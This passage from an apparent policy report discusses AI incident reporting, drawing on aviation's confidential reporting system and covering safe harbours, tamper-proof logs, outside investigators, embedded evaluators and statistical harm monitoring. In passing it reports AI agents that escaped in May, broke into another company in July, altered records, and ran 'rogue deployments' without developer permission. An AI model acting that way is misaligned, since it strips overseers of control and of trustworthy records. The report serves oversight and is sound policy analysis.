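Planting failures takes fewer resources than monitoring every token, but planted failures can't easily imitate an agent that has learned to hide. Too many drills can make staff assume that a real alert is another drill. A developer that plants its own failures has some reason to make them easy to detect, so an outside tester should write at least some of them.

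### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Wei and Heim call NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System the usual gold standard for voluntary reporting and say it has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, handed the system to NASA, which has neither power. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the system combines confidentiality with limited immunity.

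To keep reports confidential, NASA removes the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamps it with the date and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA doesn't ask for the reports and can't use them to punish anyone, except for reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on with the names included.

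Immunity matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
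- The pilot can prove that they reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

A pilot who makes a mistake therefore gains from reporting it quickly, whether or not anyone else noticed. In return, investigators get explanations that instruments can't provide. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that there is no substitute for knowing why a person made an error.

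The reports can't be used to calculate how often mistakes happen. Filing is voluntary for most people, and a count of reports doesn't include the flights on which nothing went wrong. Immunity also affects which mistakes pilots report. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times and controllers notice 100 of these errors. If pilots report 60% of the errors that controllers noticed and 5% of the others, NASA receives 60 + 45 = 105 reports. If better radar lets controllers notice 200 of the errors, NASA receives 120 + 40 = 160 reports, about 50% more, even though pilots made the same number of errors.

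NASA also tried asking pilots directly how often various events happened to them. The National Academies found that for rare events, a few odd answers could completely distort the estimated rates. In one example, 161 pilots reported a total of 541 accidental landings without clearance, an average of more than three each.

### Would the aviation model work for AI?

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation reporting system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. They also have almost no unions of the kind that help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

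A confidential channel for individual employees may be more realistic, since it doesn't require the company to join. But the immunity would need to differ from that offered to pilots, who fear losing their licences, because AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear their employer. Confidentiality would also be harder to guarantee, because only a few people might know enough to report on an unreleased model.

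IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours, which protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. This protection would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant of failures. If it is too broad, however, a company could escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it, and the people it harmed might lose their legal claims.

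The aviation rules suggest a reasonable limit for a safe harbour. Under similar rules, OpenAI could have received protection if it had reported the May escape by about 5 June and the regulator accepted that the escape had harmed nobody. Reporting the July break-in would not have earned protection, because the break-in harmed another company. No direct evidence yet shows that a safe harbour would make AI developers report more, which is a good reason to begin with a pilot, as GovAI suggests.

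### Better records and outside investigators

An investigation depends on the traces a failure leaves, and in both the Hugging Face and wiki cases outsiders could not be sure whose agents had left them. GovAI's recommendations on attribution and data preservation would help. Some agents altered records in July, so records also need to be kept where agents can't alter them.

The main drawbacks of keeping logs are the storage they need and the risk to privacy. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logs of users' conversations raise privacy concerns even when a company removes names or combines the data. This is a serious objection to keeping everything customers type, but a much weaker one to keeping logs of training and testing, where the Hugging Face and wiki incidents began and where customers are usually not involved.

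METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder, they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. That is more access than the July investigators had. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would be practical only for a few cases. (METR is an obvious candidate to carry out such investigations, so it isn't a neutral judge of the need for them.)

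Even a limited outside investigation can reveal details missing from a company's own report. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, while METR's report quotes it directly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency for AI incidents. Aviation already has such an agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. Wei and Heim say companies cooperate with the board partly because it cannot regulate them and because participants get access to the findings.

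Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer before anything goes wrong. They might notice a warning sign that staff have become used to, or question a decision to continue a test. The closest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information. METR concluded that agents used inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission. The report came out in May, so outside access produced a relevant warning two months before the break-in, but the warning didn't prevent the attack.

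Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify developers' safety claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access. Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. Given the results of the experiment in Gujarat, it would be sensible for someone other than the developer to choose and pay evaluators.

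### When there is no single event to report

Near-miss rules and investigations both need an incident, so they don't help with a harm that continues at a low level among millions of users. For example, OpenAI finds signs of serious mental health risk in about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which the developer measures the harm's usual rate, sets a tolerance around it, and reports abnormal changes.

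The size of the sample determines how small a change the developer can detect. If it checks n users each week and the usual rate is p, a common choice of alarm level for a rare harm is

alarm level = p + 3√(p/n)

If the usual rate is 0.07% and the sample is a million users, the alarm goes off when the measured rate reaches about 0.078%, an increase of 11%. Chance alone would set it off about once in 14 years. With a sample of 10,000 users, the measured rate would have to more than double, to about 0.15%, to set off the alarm.

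The approach treats the existing level of harm as normal, even if that level is unacceptable. It can also miss gradual increases. If the developer compares each week only with the one before, a rate that grows by 5% a week could double in about 14 weeks without raising an alarm. Gomez and colleagues would therefore also require reports for sustained increases and for rates above a fixed threshold.

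Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with these. Both have published one-off studies rather than continuous figures. Until regulators settle the definitions and baselines, each developer will in effect set its own. Even with shared definitions, a developer's measured rate will change whenever it improves its detector, so it should run the old and new detectors together for a while.

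### What companies and governments have adopted

The table lists the main measures companies and governments had announced by late 2026. The entry on embedded evaluators is based on a report by the news agency ANI, and the entry on the White House accord is based on Associated Press reporting.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Alerts within 30 minutes and a pause if staff can't rule out a real problem | OpenAI adopted this in August |
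| Automatic shutdown if staff don't respond to an alert | OpenAI is still building it |
| Monitoring of every token when training the most capable models | OpenAI has required this since August |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to match it |
| Yearly independent audits | Illinois law requires them from 2028 |
| Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September |
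| Mandatory near-miss reports and independent investigations | Proposals only |

OpenAI's new rules are the most concrete of these measures, but they are company policy, so OpenAI can change them. The pause rule also depends on staff, who are "expected to pause" the work, according to OpenAI's report, but may not do so when a deadline is close.

The promise of embedded evaluators will mean little until the companies say what the evaluators are allowed to see, whether they can publish without permission, and who can dismiss them. METR tentatively plans another assessment like its Frontier Risk Report for late 2026. The White House accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks only its reputation. The Illinois audits are binding, but they won't look for unreported incidents.

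*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes FRONTIER, a federal bill introduced in the summer of 2026 that would require independent audits and incident reports and override state laws in three areas. Whether the bill would bring more failures to light depends largely on whether its definition of an incident is wider than the one California, New York and Illinois now share.
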